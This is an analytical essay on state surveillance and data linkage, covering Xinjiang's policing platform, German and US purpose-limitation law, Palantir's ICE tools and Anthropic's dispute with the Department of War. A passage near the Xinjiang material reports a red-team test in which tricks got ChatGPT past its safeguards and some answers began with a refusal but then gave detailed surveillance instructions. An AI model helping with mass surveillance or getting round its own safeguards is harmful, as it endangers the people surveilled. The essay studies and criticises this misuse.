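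On the evening of 8 January 2026, about twelve hours before the monthly jobs report came out, Trump posted a chart from his confidential briefing. It showed that businesses had added 654,000 jobs since the previous January while government had shed 181,000. The figures were real, but the full report showed that 2025 had the smallest annual job growth outside a recession since 2003, according to Newsday (2026). "When people give me things, I post them," Trump said. The rule bars such disclosures, Fortune (2026) noted, but Groshen said that earlier offenders had mostly received light punishment. The BLS has also mistimed releases accidentally. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that an inspector general found the agency had released inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024 and still needed better safeguards.

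Early access to an oracle would be harder to limit, because its controller may be the only person who knows that an answer exists.

A public register of questions would address this problem. It could work like a clinical trial registry: the system would log each question before producing an answer, so anyone could see which answers were never published. The public would then know that the minister had asked about the dam, and withholding the answer would count against the minister. A register would also expose a controller who asked the same question in ten ways and published only the most flattering answer.

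Some entries would have to stay secret, because a question can identify a person or reveal what a government suspects. If the register left those entries out, the controller could hide embarrassing questions among them. The register could instead list them by date and broad subject and release the wording later, although somebody independent would still have to check that the controller wasn't overusing the "national security" label.

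A register does not prevent slanted questions. The government in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model announces its test openly and reports every result, so it would comply fully, and the register would even make its commitment more believable. The remedy is to let other people question the oracle too. In the policy example, if one opponent could ask the same oracle plainly whether the policy is good and publish the answer, the government's chance of winning support would fall from 60 per cent to 30.

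## Xinjiang's policing platform: lists made by software, arrests made by people

In the strike example, a governor asked for a list of names and could have everyone on it arrested. By 2017, police in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, were working from similar lists. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform produced them during a campaign of mass detention against the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

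### From a meter reading to a knock on the door

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. They learned a lot about what officials had to collect and do, but less about how the software picked its targets, because they did not log in to the central system.

The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries, and petrol stations where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. "Wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and gates at some checkpoints secretly collected the same information from devices people carried through. Officials added more during home visits, including a person's height, blood type, religion and politics. The system linked all of this to the person's identity card number.

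The app's code listed 36 "person types" for special attention. They included people who had served sentences for security offences, but also people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", seldom used their front door, or given up their smartphone. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

Many alerts concerned gaps in the records rather than harm to anyone. A person might be using somebody else's phone, a household might contain more people than it had reported, or an identity card might have gone "off-grid". In Scott's terms, being illegible was itself a ground for suspicion. Leaving a registered address had made Dutch Jews much harder to find, but in Xinjiang it could trigger an alert.

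Unusual electricity use led to a visit in roughly these steps:

1. The platform sent an officer the household's meter readings and the dates of the unusual use.
2. The officer asked for an explanation and chose one from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation, or "other".
3. The officer recorded whether the police should investigate further, and why.
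4. The app returned the report to the central system.

The code listed three possible actions for people the system picked out at a checkpoint: collect information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

The app also monitored officials, recording their GPS position when they submitted information and scoring their performance for their superiors. This would have made it harder for an officer in Xinjiang to invent a home visit than it was for party bosses in Ryazan to invent meat deliveries, which they could do for a year. Officers also had less room to refuse quietly, since a supervisor could see which tasks they had left undone. Refusing was dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

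### One week in June 2017

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, leaked documents that included four bulletins about the platform. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, the documents reached reporters through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and several experts confirmed that they were authentic. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

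The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. "Education and training" was the official name for the camps.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Share of those flagged | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68 per cent | none listed |
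| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75 per cent | 542 |
| Kizilsu (Kezhou) | 2,596 | 737 | 28 per cent | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55 per cent | 79 |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64 per cent | 706 |

The four numbers in the first column add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The camp and detention figures add up correctly. Officials also put 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. That leaves 419 of the stated total with no recorded outcome. ICIJ reported that the 706 were formally arrested, but according to the translated bulletin they were criminally detained, which is an earlier step in Chinese law. None of these discrepancies changes the main finding that about two-thirds of the people flagged that week lost their liberty.

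The differences between prefectures suggest that what happened to people did not depend on the list alone. Hotan criminally detained about one in six of those flagged, and Kashgar apparently none. The people on the lists may have differed, but the instructions also left officials some choice. Officials were to weigh the type and number of a person's tags, and deal more severely with people who had several or belonged to a "gang". A public official who had broken no rules could write a guarantee and go back to work, and a student might receive only "criticism and education".

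Some of the people officials failed to detain had moved away. In other cases the phone had no real name attached, or somebody was using a dead person's papers. The bulletin also criticizes mediocre work and describes some public employees and students as "difficult to handle". Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, wrote on the bulletin that local leaders should check people more intensively and report back.

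### Whether the flags were true

Like an oracle, the platform supplied information and left people to act on it. Officials could search for someone by name or address, and see a full profile if a superior approved. Some of its output reads like an oracle's answer to a factual question. The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports that 1,535 people from Xinjiang had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. According to its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), at least 4,122 people had opened and closed accounts three or more times on the same identity card.

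The platform sent out alerts and assigned tasks without being queried, and its warnings restricted where people could go. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall about a week after the police released him from detention. Officers told him to stay out of public places and said the list changed every day. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the leaked documents for ICIJ, described the platform as a "command and control" system that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Human Rights Watch is more sceptical that the system was intelligent, because much of it seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner.

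An alert from such a rule combined a factual claim about a person with a judgement that the person was "suspicious". The factual claim was often true, but not always. When one woman told the police that she had had her phone number for eleven years, the officer said she was lying and it was seven, so either she or his information was wrong. If "suspicious" meant likely to commit violence, the judgement must have been false for nearly everyone, since many of the behaviours on the list had no clear connection to terrorism. If it only meant that the authorities wanted the person checked, it was true by definition, and better data would never have corrected it. The same alert could therefore contain a true statement that was used unjustly and a false claim that the person was dangerous.

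An honest oracle would have separated what a person had done from the risk he posed. It might have told an officer that a man gave up his smartphone in March, and that his chance of committing violence in the next year was one in 500,000. This would have embarrassed a government that claimed to target terrorists "with precision", but the man might still have been detained. As ICIJ reads the documents, officials were to detain people in almost any circumstances unless they could rule out suspicion. Bulletin No. 2 applied such a test to people who had gone abroad. No well-calibrated forecast of human behaviour can put a risk at exactly zero, so even a very low probability would not clear anyone under this rule.

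### Rare targets and false flags

The command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) started a search for terrorists among the users of Zapya, a phone app. ICIJ puts the number of users in Xinjiang at almost 2 million. A search for a few people among millions mostly flags the wrong people, even when the test is very accurate.

Suppose 1,000 people in a region of 10 million belong to a banned group. A test flags 99 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 990 members, but it also flags about 99,990 other people, so about 99 in every 100 people on the list are not members. In general, the probability that a flagged person is a member is

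sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of the population in the group, s is the share of members that the test finds, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, f matters far more than s. Finding every member instead of 99 per cent would add only ten correct flags.

| Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found | False flags | Chance that a flagged person is a member | People to check per member found |
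|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 990 | 99,990 | 1 per cent | 102 |
| 0.01 per cent | 990 | about 1,000 | 50 per cent | 2 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 990 | 10 | 99 per cent | 1 |

If the government jails everyone on the list, cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent spares about 99,000 bystanders. That benefit is why critics of predictive policing pay so much attention to false positives.

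If the jails have room for only 2,000 people, the police can hold about one in fifty of those flagged by the first test. If they choose at random, they jail about 20 members and 1,980 bystanders. Everyone flagged by the second test fits, so they jail 990 members and about 1,000 bystanders. A member's chance of being jailed rises from 2 per cent to 99 per cent with no more cells or police. This is true whether the group plants bombs or prints newsletters. A more accurate test also leaves fewer innocent families with a reason to protest.

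Some rulers may prefer a system that makes errors. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness of the investigations was part of how state terror works. People who can't tell what is forbidden avoid anything that might be. Many former residents said they had stopped discussing anything substantial with their families or neighbours, or on social media. Accuracy matters more to a ruler who wants to remove particular opponents without disturbing everyone else. It may have mattered very little in parts of Xinjiang, where police in some villages reportedly had orders to detain nearly 40 per cent of adults.

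### Facial recognition and later protests

It is hard to say how much the platform added to repression in Xinjiang, because around the same time the authorities were building camps, opening police stations on street corners and sending officials to stay in people's homes. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition across China. This technology is narrower, since it only identifies people by their faces, and local police forces bought it at different times and in different amounts.

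"AI-tocracy" combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Something else, such as economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the police software purchases. The researchers repeated the estimate using only the variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but is unlikely to affect a police software budget in other ways. This gave a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24,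 so the higher figures deserve some caution.

Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because the places that bought most of it were also the most restless. The researchers looked instead at how prefectures responded when the weather favoured protest. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A)

Here A is the amount of facial recognition technology the local police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how much the weather favours unrest, both in standard deviations from the average. The model also allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for events that affected all of them at once. In the basic version, β₂ was 0.92 and β₃ was −0.23. A one-unit rise in W therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in one with a standard deviation more.

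Several checks support this result. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. High-resolution cameras had no effect on their own, but combining them with facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by at least half. This fits the idea that pictures of a crowd are of limited use until somebody can identify the people in them. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and controlling for past hiring barely changed the estimate. This suggests that better identification reduced unrest without extra police, and so that information adds something to force.

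The evidence is not experimental, because prefectures chose how much to buy. The basic estimate of β₃ is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it is significant at the 5 per cent level with the full set of controls. The counts of unrest come from news reports, which Chinese censors influence, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts issued by regional governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of police contracts there. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

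They also found that in the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Buying tools for repression may therefore help fund the development of better ones.

### Language models as assistants to the police

Police surveillance also needs plans, code and paperwork, and there is now evidence that people ask chatbots for all three. In February 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts that it traced to China. Hussain (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that the account holders had been using ChatGPT to fix code for a tool meant to spot human rights protests on social media and inform the Chinese authorities.

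That October OpenAI described two more bans. One user asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other foreign sites for political, ethnic and religious content, including some that would be censored on Chinese sites. OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used the probe. The other user, who probably had links to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records to detect journeys by listed Uyghurs, according to The Washington Times (2025). Human Rights Watch found the same kind of rule in the Xinjiang app.

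OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), discusses an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help the account's user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) deals mainly with influence operations, but describes AI surveillance and censorship as part of a wider danger.

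In the two cases from October, ChatGPT helped with documents but did not carry out the surveillance. A competent contractor could have written the same proposals, so ChatGPT probably did little more than save time. OpenAI knew about the requests because they passed through its service, and it chose which cases to publish. If a police force ran a model on its own computers, no company could see its requests or ban it.

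A refusal may also be incomplete. Hussain tested the public version of ChatGPT with 110 surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks to get round its safeguards. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave detailed instructions. The requests were not a representative sample, and some resembled ordinary technical work, so these figures do not show how often ChatGPT would help a real police force.

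Language models could make more difference by reading private messages and visit reports and passing on only the few that mattered. The Xinjiang platform created so much work that one official lamented that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up, and Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so many investigations by hand. A model that did this reading would remove much of that limit.

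Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared the Xinjiang platform with systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. In both democracies and autocracies, they found that police used data collected for ordinary administration, legal limits were weak, and human reviewers did not do the checking that was supposed to restrain the software. They picked the six systems partly because public documents about them were available, so the comparison can't show how common these failings are.

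## Joining government databases: Germany in 1983 and the United States since 2025

The Xinjiang platform depended on a single identity number, which linked a person's electricity meter to his phone and his journeys. Most democracies hold comparable records, but in separate offices. The main legal barrier to combining them is purpose limitation, the rule that a government may not take data it collected for one purpose and use it for another without new authority. West Germany's constitutional court adopted a strict version of this rule in 1983. In the United States, where the rule is set by ordinary statutes, the federal government has been joining records on a large scale since 2025, and judges disagree about how much of this is legal.

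### How three files identify one person

Suppose a newspaper in a town of 40,000 adults prints an anonymous letter about waste at a chemical plant. The writer mentions that she works there, had treatment for asthma last winter, and lives by the river. Tax records show that 400 adults work at the plant, the health service treated 800 for asthma, and the address register lists 500 in the riverside streets. Each office alone could only narrow the search to several hundred people.

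If the three facts are unrelated to each other, the expected number of other people who match all of them is

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.0125 = 0.1

Here N is the number of adults and each p is the share of them in one of the files. The writer has about a 90 per cent chance of being the only match. But plant workers may well live near the plant and have bad lungs, which would make matches more common. Even if matches were ten times as common, the joined files would list about two people.

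Removing names from the files would not protect her for long. If the adults' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, there are about 43,800 combinations of birth date and sex, and roughly 40 per cent of the town's adults have a combination that no other adult there shares. Adding their postal district, one of ten, raises this to about 91 per cent. Anyone with two nameless files that both contain these details can match most of the entries in one to those in the other.

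Joining databases also has good uses. A man who collects unemployment benefits in one state while earning wages in another may have an ordinary record in each, and only someone who sees both records can tell that he is cheating.

### The census that West Germany had to postpone

Under an act of March 1982, everyone in West Germany had to answer census questions about their religious affiliation, schooling, employer, journey to work and housing, or risk a fine. The government had good reasons to want the answers, since the last census dated from 1970 and population figures determined each state's votes in the upper house of parliament and constituency boundaries. Bavaria alone counted more than a hundred legal provisions that referred to population figures.

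The act also let town halls use the census answers to correct their civil registers, which recorded who lived where. Suppose a student was still registered at her parents' house but truthfully gave the census her new address in Cologne. The town hall could then correct her entry, and it had a duty to share its register with other authorities. The act forbade officials to use the information for measures against her, but she could not foresee which officials would receive it or why.

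The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April 1983, shortly before it was due to start. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* upheld the questions, even the one on religion, but struck down the correction of the registers and two provisions for passing individual answers to ministries, other public bodies and local councils. These transfers left out names, but the judges thought the remaining details would make people easy to identify. The court upheld transfers to researchers, which left out both names and addresses.

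The judgment rests on a right to "informational self-determination", which the judges derived from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. It means that individuals should in principle decide who learns what about them. The judges argued that people will tend to stay away from a demonstration if they think the authorities may be recording who attends, which harms democracy as well as the people concerned. They also held that, because computers can link files, it can "no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant". For example, a harmless address can become sensitive when someone combines it with a tax file and a medical record.

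Parliament may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, but only through a law that states its purpose clearly and permits collecting only the data that purpose requires. For personal data that an office uses in its ordinary work, such as tax or welfare records, the judges required strict purpose limitation. The law must specify what each item is for, officials may not stockpile data for purposes they have yet to define, and one agency may not obtain another's data just by asking for assistance.

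The judges accepted that statistics can't work this way, because nobody knows in advance which questions planners will need to answer. Statisticians may therefore collect data for many uses, provided they keep individual answers confidential and make them anonymous as soon as possible. But an office may not collect answers under the looser rules for statistics and then use them to administer the people who gave them.

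The judges also argued, on practical grounds, that people who don't trust a census give false answers or none. If so, a strict barrier between files improves the data, and a government that breaches it to get better information may make its data worse. The Russian census of 1897 suffered from this kind of distrust.

Before another census could go ahead, parliament had to add safeguards:

- Officials had to tell people their rights in writing.
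- They had to keep names, addresses and identification numbers apart from the answers and delete them as early as possible, under the supervision of a data protection officer.
- They could not send census-takers to the streets near their own homes, or use officials with a conflict of interest.

Parliament passed a new census law in 1985 that left out the register correction, and the count took place in May 1987 despite calls for a boycott. *The birth of informational self-determination*, by the blogger poklaszlo (2023), credits the judgment with a lasting effect on data protection law.

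The 1983 judgment did not keep German records apart permanently. The judges rejected replacing the census with existing registers, partly because linking them would intrude on people at least as much as a census would, and warned that a uniform personal identifier could make personality profiles possible. Germany's 2011 census nonetheless relied mainly on registers, and a 2021 law made the tax number a common identifier for many of them. But because of the judgment, parliament had to legislate openly for each step and defend it.

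### The American order against "information silos"

The closest American equivalent is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without that person's consent. The broadest of its exceptions covers "routine use", which the act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies must also give public notice before changing what a system of records does.

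On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order to remove "information silos". The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse, and to authorise agencies to share and consolidate their data. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind any guidance that prevented this. The order also requires "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by outside companies. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it could not by itself repeal the Privacy Act. A bill introduced that December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into law.

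The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) summarises the administration's case that agencies cannot detect fraud and overpayments if they can't see each other's records. The argument is strong as far as it goes. Separate files protect the man with two incomes as well as the woman who wrote the letter, and taxpayers pay for duplicated work. An elected government can also say it is only trying to enforce laws that Congress passed.

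But an agency can detect the man with two incomes by asking a narrow question, such as whether this claimant earned wages in March, without general access to every unclassified record. The watchdog group POGO argues that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. The order mentions only waste, fraud and abuse, so the best evidence on POGO's second claim is what agencies did with particular files.

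### Tax addresses for immigration officers

After the Watergate scandal revealed abuses of tax information under President Nixon, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025, under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. It had given ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped the sharing (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

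The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asked about. The IRS's procedure accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, even if it was not a real postal code. On 8 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order blocking the practice. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking that each disclosure was legal. She called the government's argument that the ruling hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

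The address requirement limited the questions ICE could ask. An officer who must already have an address can check it against the tax file, but can't easily use the file to search for people whose whereabouts are unknown. Once any five digits were accepted as an address, ICE could use the file to find people. Those people had given the IRS their addresses to pay tax, and some may now decide that filing a return is too dangerous. If many stop filing, the government will lose revenue as well as addresses, much as the German judges would have predicted.

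### A citizenship check for 65 million voters

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme, or SAVE, dates from 1986. For decades it let public bodies check whether noncitizens qualified for benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and allowed searches for many people at once. The order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a state now checks its voters:

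1. The state uploads identifying details, such as names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which searches for a match.
3. That agency sends DHS the person's full name, birth date, full Social Security number and citizenship status.
4. SAVE either confirms to the state that the voter is a citizen or asks for more information.
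5. If SAVE still can't confirm it, the state must ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

The state receives little more than a yes or an "unconfirmed", which resembles an oracle's answer to a narrow question. But when the state asks such a question about everybody, it still gets a list. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government told the court that it had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,300. In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 of 18 million, about one in 6,600.

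Some of the flagged voters are citizens. One plaintiff in Louisiana had become a citizen, but her Social Security record did not show it. The government has not released an error rate, but noncitizens are so rare on the rolls that even a tiny rate could make citizens a large share of those flagged. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000, that would account for about 13,000 of the 28,635. An honest oracle would do better because it would take into account that many immigrants naturalise after Social Security first records their status, and would not treat an old entry as current. Better answers would help wrongly flagged voters, but they would not settle whether the government may use Social Security records this way.

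The courts have given conflicting answers to that question. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the expanded system unlawful under the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on administrative procedure. She found that the agencies "knew that the database violates those statutory protections" (Swenson and Hussein 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The government had also failed to give the public the notice that the Privacy Act requires (Joffe-Block 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). An appeals panel voted two to one against suspending the ruling. The majority held that the government had raised some of its central arguments too late, and had not made a strong enough case even with those arguments included (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, D.C. Circuit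 2026).

On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use the system again while the case continues. It relied on a 1996 immigration law under which, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, nobody may restrict sending DHS information about citizenship or immigration status. The majority thought this probably overrides the Privacy Act. It also noted that the same law requires DHS to answer states that ask about someone's citizenship. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the 1996 law bars officials and agencies from imposing restrictions but leaves in place other statutes' limits on disclosure. She added that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised voters. The order indicates how the court is likely to rule on the case itself.

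The administration lost a related case soon afterwards. On 9 October Sooknanan struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting, analysing and distributing the personal information of millions of voters. She refused on 2 November to suspend that decision while the government appealed (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

In the United States, purpose limitation therefore protected tax records, which have their own detailed statute, but for now it does not protect Social Security records, for which the Supreme Court found a competing statute. The German judges would probably have objected to the 1996 clause itself, because it authorises transfers without specifying exactly which data they may include or what the recipient may do with them. The judges had struck down parts of the census act for lesser defects.

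### Palantir's maps and confidence scores

Officers in the field can do little with joined records unless someone turns them into places to go. The software company Palantir has worked with ICE since 2014, and in April 2025 it won a contract worth almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reports that ICE wanted help with "targeting and enforcement prioritization".

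Another Palantir tool, ELITE, is closer to the governor's oracle in the strike example. It maps potential deportation targets, produces a dossier on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address, according to internal ICE materials that the news site 404 Media obtained. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) explains that the data come from government databases, private data brokers and the open internet. DHS describes the tool more modestly, as a source of "normalized address data" that is not supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description exempts the tool from the stricter oversight that applies to "high impact" AI.

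Sworn testimony from an ICE official in Oregon fits the first account better. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a very critical blog post, quotes the official as saying that officers would not go to a house with one pin and a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there, and would prefer "a more dense population". Palantir's user guide warns against using the software to choose places where many people might be detained.

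If the scores are well calibrated, officers who visit twenty separate houses, each with one pin at 10 per cent, would find two people on average. At an apartment block with 40 pins at 30 per cent, they would find an average of twelve in one trip. Using the scores spares some families a pointless visit, but it also leads officers to the block, where they will meet hundreds of neighbours who are not on any list. It is unknown whether the real scores are this reliable, because ICE has published nothing on their accuracy.

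The Dutch register's main weakness was that it became much less useful once people had left their registered homes. A score for the current address also partly overcomes this weakness, because people who move today leave traces in many files, and software can compare these to estimate where they went.

Restrictions on who may use the tool seem loose. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE gave new employees access before they had passed background checks and never published the legally required privacy assessment.

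### Buying records instead of demanding them

Data brokers sell records of people's addresses, purchases and movements, which they collect from phone apps, loyalty cards and other sources. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have interpreted the ruling as covering data they compel a company to hand over, but not data they buy.

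Purpose limitation barely restricts these purchases. The IRS collected addresses under a statute that specifies their purpose, whereas an app that sells its users' locations has usually obtained their consent, in small print, to almost any use. An agency that loses in court over one file may therefore be able to buy a rough substitute. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that ELITE's precise sources are not in the public record, so outsiders cannot tell how far purchased data could replace the missing tax addresses.

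In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote on it. Government purchases of such data were part of the background to Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

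### When a model can infer the missing field

Some legal protections work by leaving a field blank or locking it away. A model can often estimate the blank field from clues like the surnames that Lentz told Dutch mayors to look for. Suppose 2 per cent of a city's people belong to a banned church. The model looks at a man's surname, which is ten times as common among members as among others, his street, which is five times as common, and his habit of never working on Wednesday evenings, which is four times as common. If the three clues are independent, the odds that he is a member are

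(2 / 98) × 10 × 5 × 4 ≈ 4.1

That is a probability of about 80 per cent, although no file records anyone's religion.

Purpose limitation still seems relevant, because the German judges applied the rule to how officials may use and link data, not to particular fields. A tax office that uses names and working hours to infer who belongs to a church is using tax data for something other than tax. That is as unlawful as copying the church membership field would have been. A rule that only lists forbidden fields will fail, because officials can infer what those fields contain from other data.

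The broader rule is harder to enforce. When the IRS sends 47,289 records to ICE, a court can examine the agreement between the agencies, the procedure and the count. But if an official types a question into a system that already has access to every file, the only evidence may be a log that his own department keeps. The rule also doesn't cover inferences from data that was never subject to it, such as purchased location records, or from data that an agency lawfully holds for the purpose in question. For example, ICE is allowed to use immigration files to look for immigrants, and a better model will infer more from them.

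Inference also has limits, so purpose limitation can still protect people. Clues can suggest that a man belongs to a church, but they are a poor way to find out which of 15,000 homes is his. Suppose officers can make 1,000 visits, and the tax file gives the right address 80 per cent of the time, while a model using purchased data gives it 30 per cent of the time. Blocking the tax file would then cut the number of people they find from 800 to 300. As models and commercial data improve, that gap will narrow and blocking the file will protect fewer people.

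### When emergency law lifts the limit

If a rule limits only how data is used, the data is still there for whoever can change the rule. In the United States, a declared emergency gives the President only the powers that statutes attach to it, so a general suspension of the Privacy Act would normally require Congress. That offers some protection, but Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records less than four months after Pearl Harbor. The SAVE case is perhaps more worrying because it required no emergency. The government relied on an immigration law that was almost thirty years old.

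The German rule is harder to lift because an ordinary statute can't override a constitutional right. Even in a crisis, parliament would have to name the purpose and persuade judges that the measure was proportionate. But the 1983 judgment allows restrictions for an overriding public interest, and judges tend to defer to governments when a threat looks serious.

The more durable protection in the judgment is the duty to delete. Once statisticians have destroyed the names and addresses from a census, the government can no longer recover them by passing an emergency law, and a model would have to infer who the respondents were from their answers. This works for a census because it needs names only until the counting is done, but a tax office can't delete addresses because it has to know where its taxpayers live.

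## Anthropic and the US Department of War: who decides what may be asked

Legislatures and courts set the limits on linking government databases. An AI supplier can also try to set limits by prohibiting some government uses in its contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two such limits in its terms for American military work. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, demanded that Anthropic drop them. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it as a risk to national security. One federal court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the department.

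One limit prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, which concerns machines that act. The other prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, which bears more directly on oracles. Claude isn't a pure oracle, since it can act as an agent when given tools. But an agency that already holds bulk data needs only answers from it, as the governor did in the strike example.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

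Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that the two sides mostly accept. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

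The terms for this work were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they always prohibited the two uses in dispute. The public knows little about what the agencies ask. News reports from April 2026 said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. Other reports linked Claude to the operation of 3 January 2026 in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

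In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

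Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

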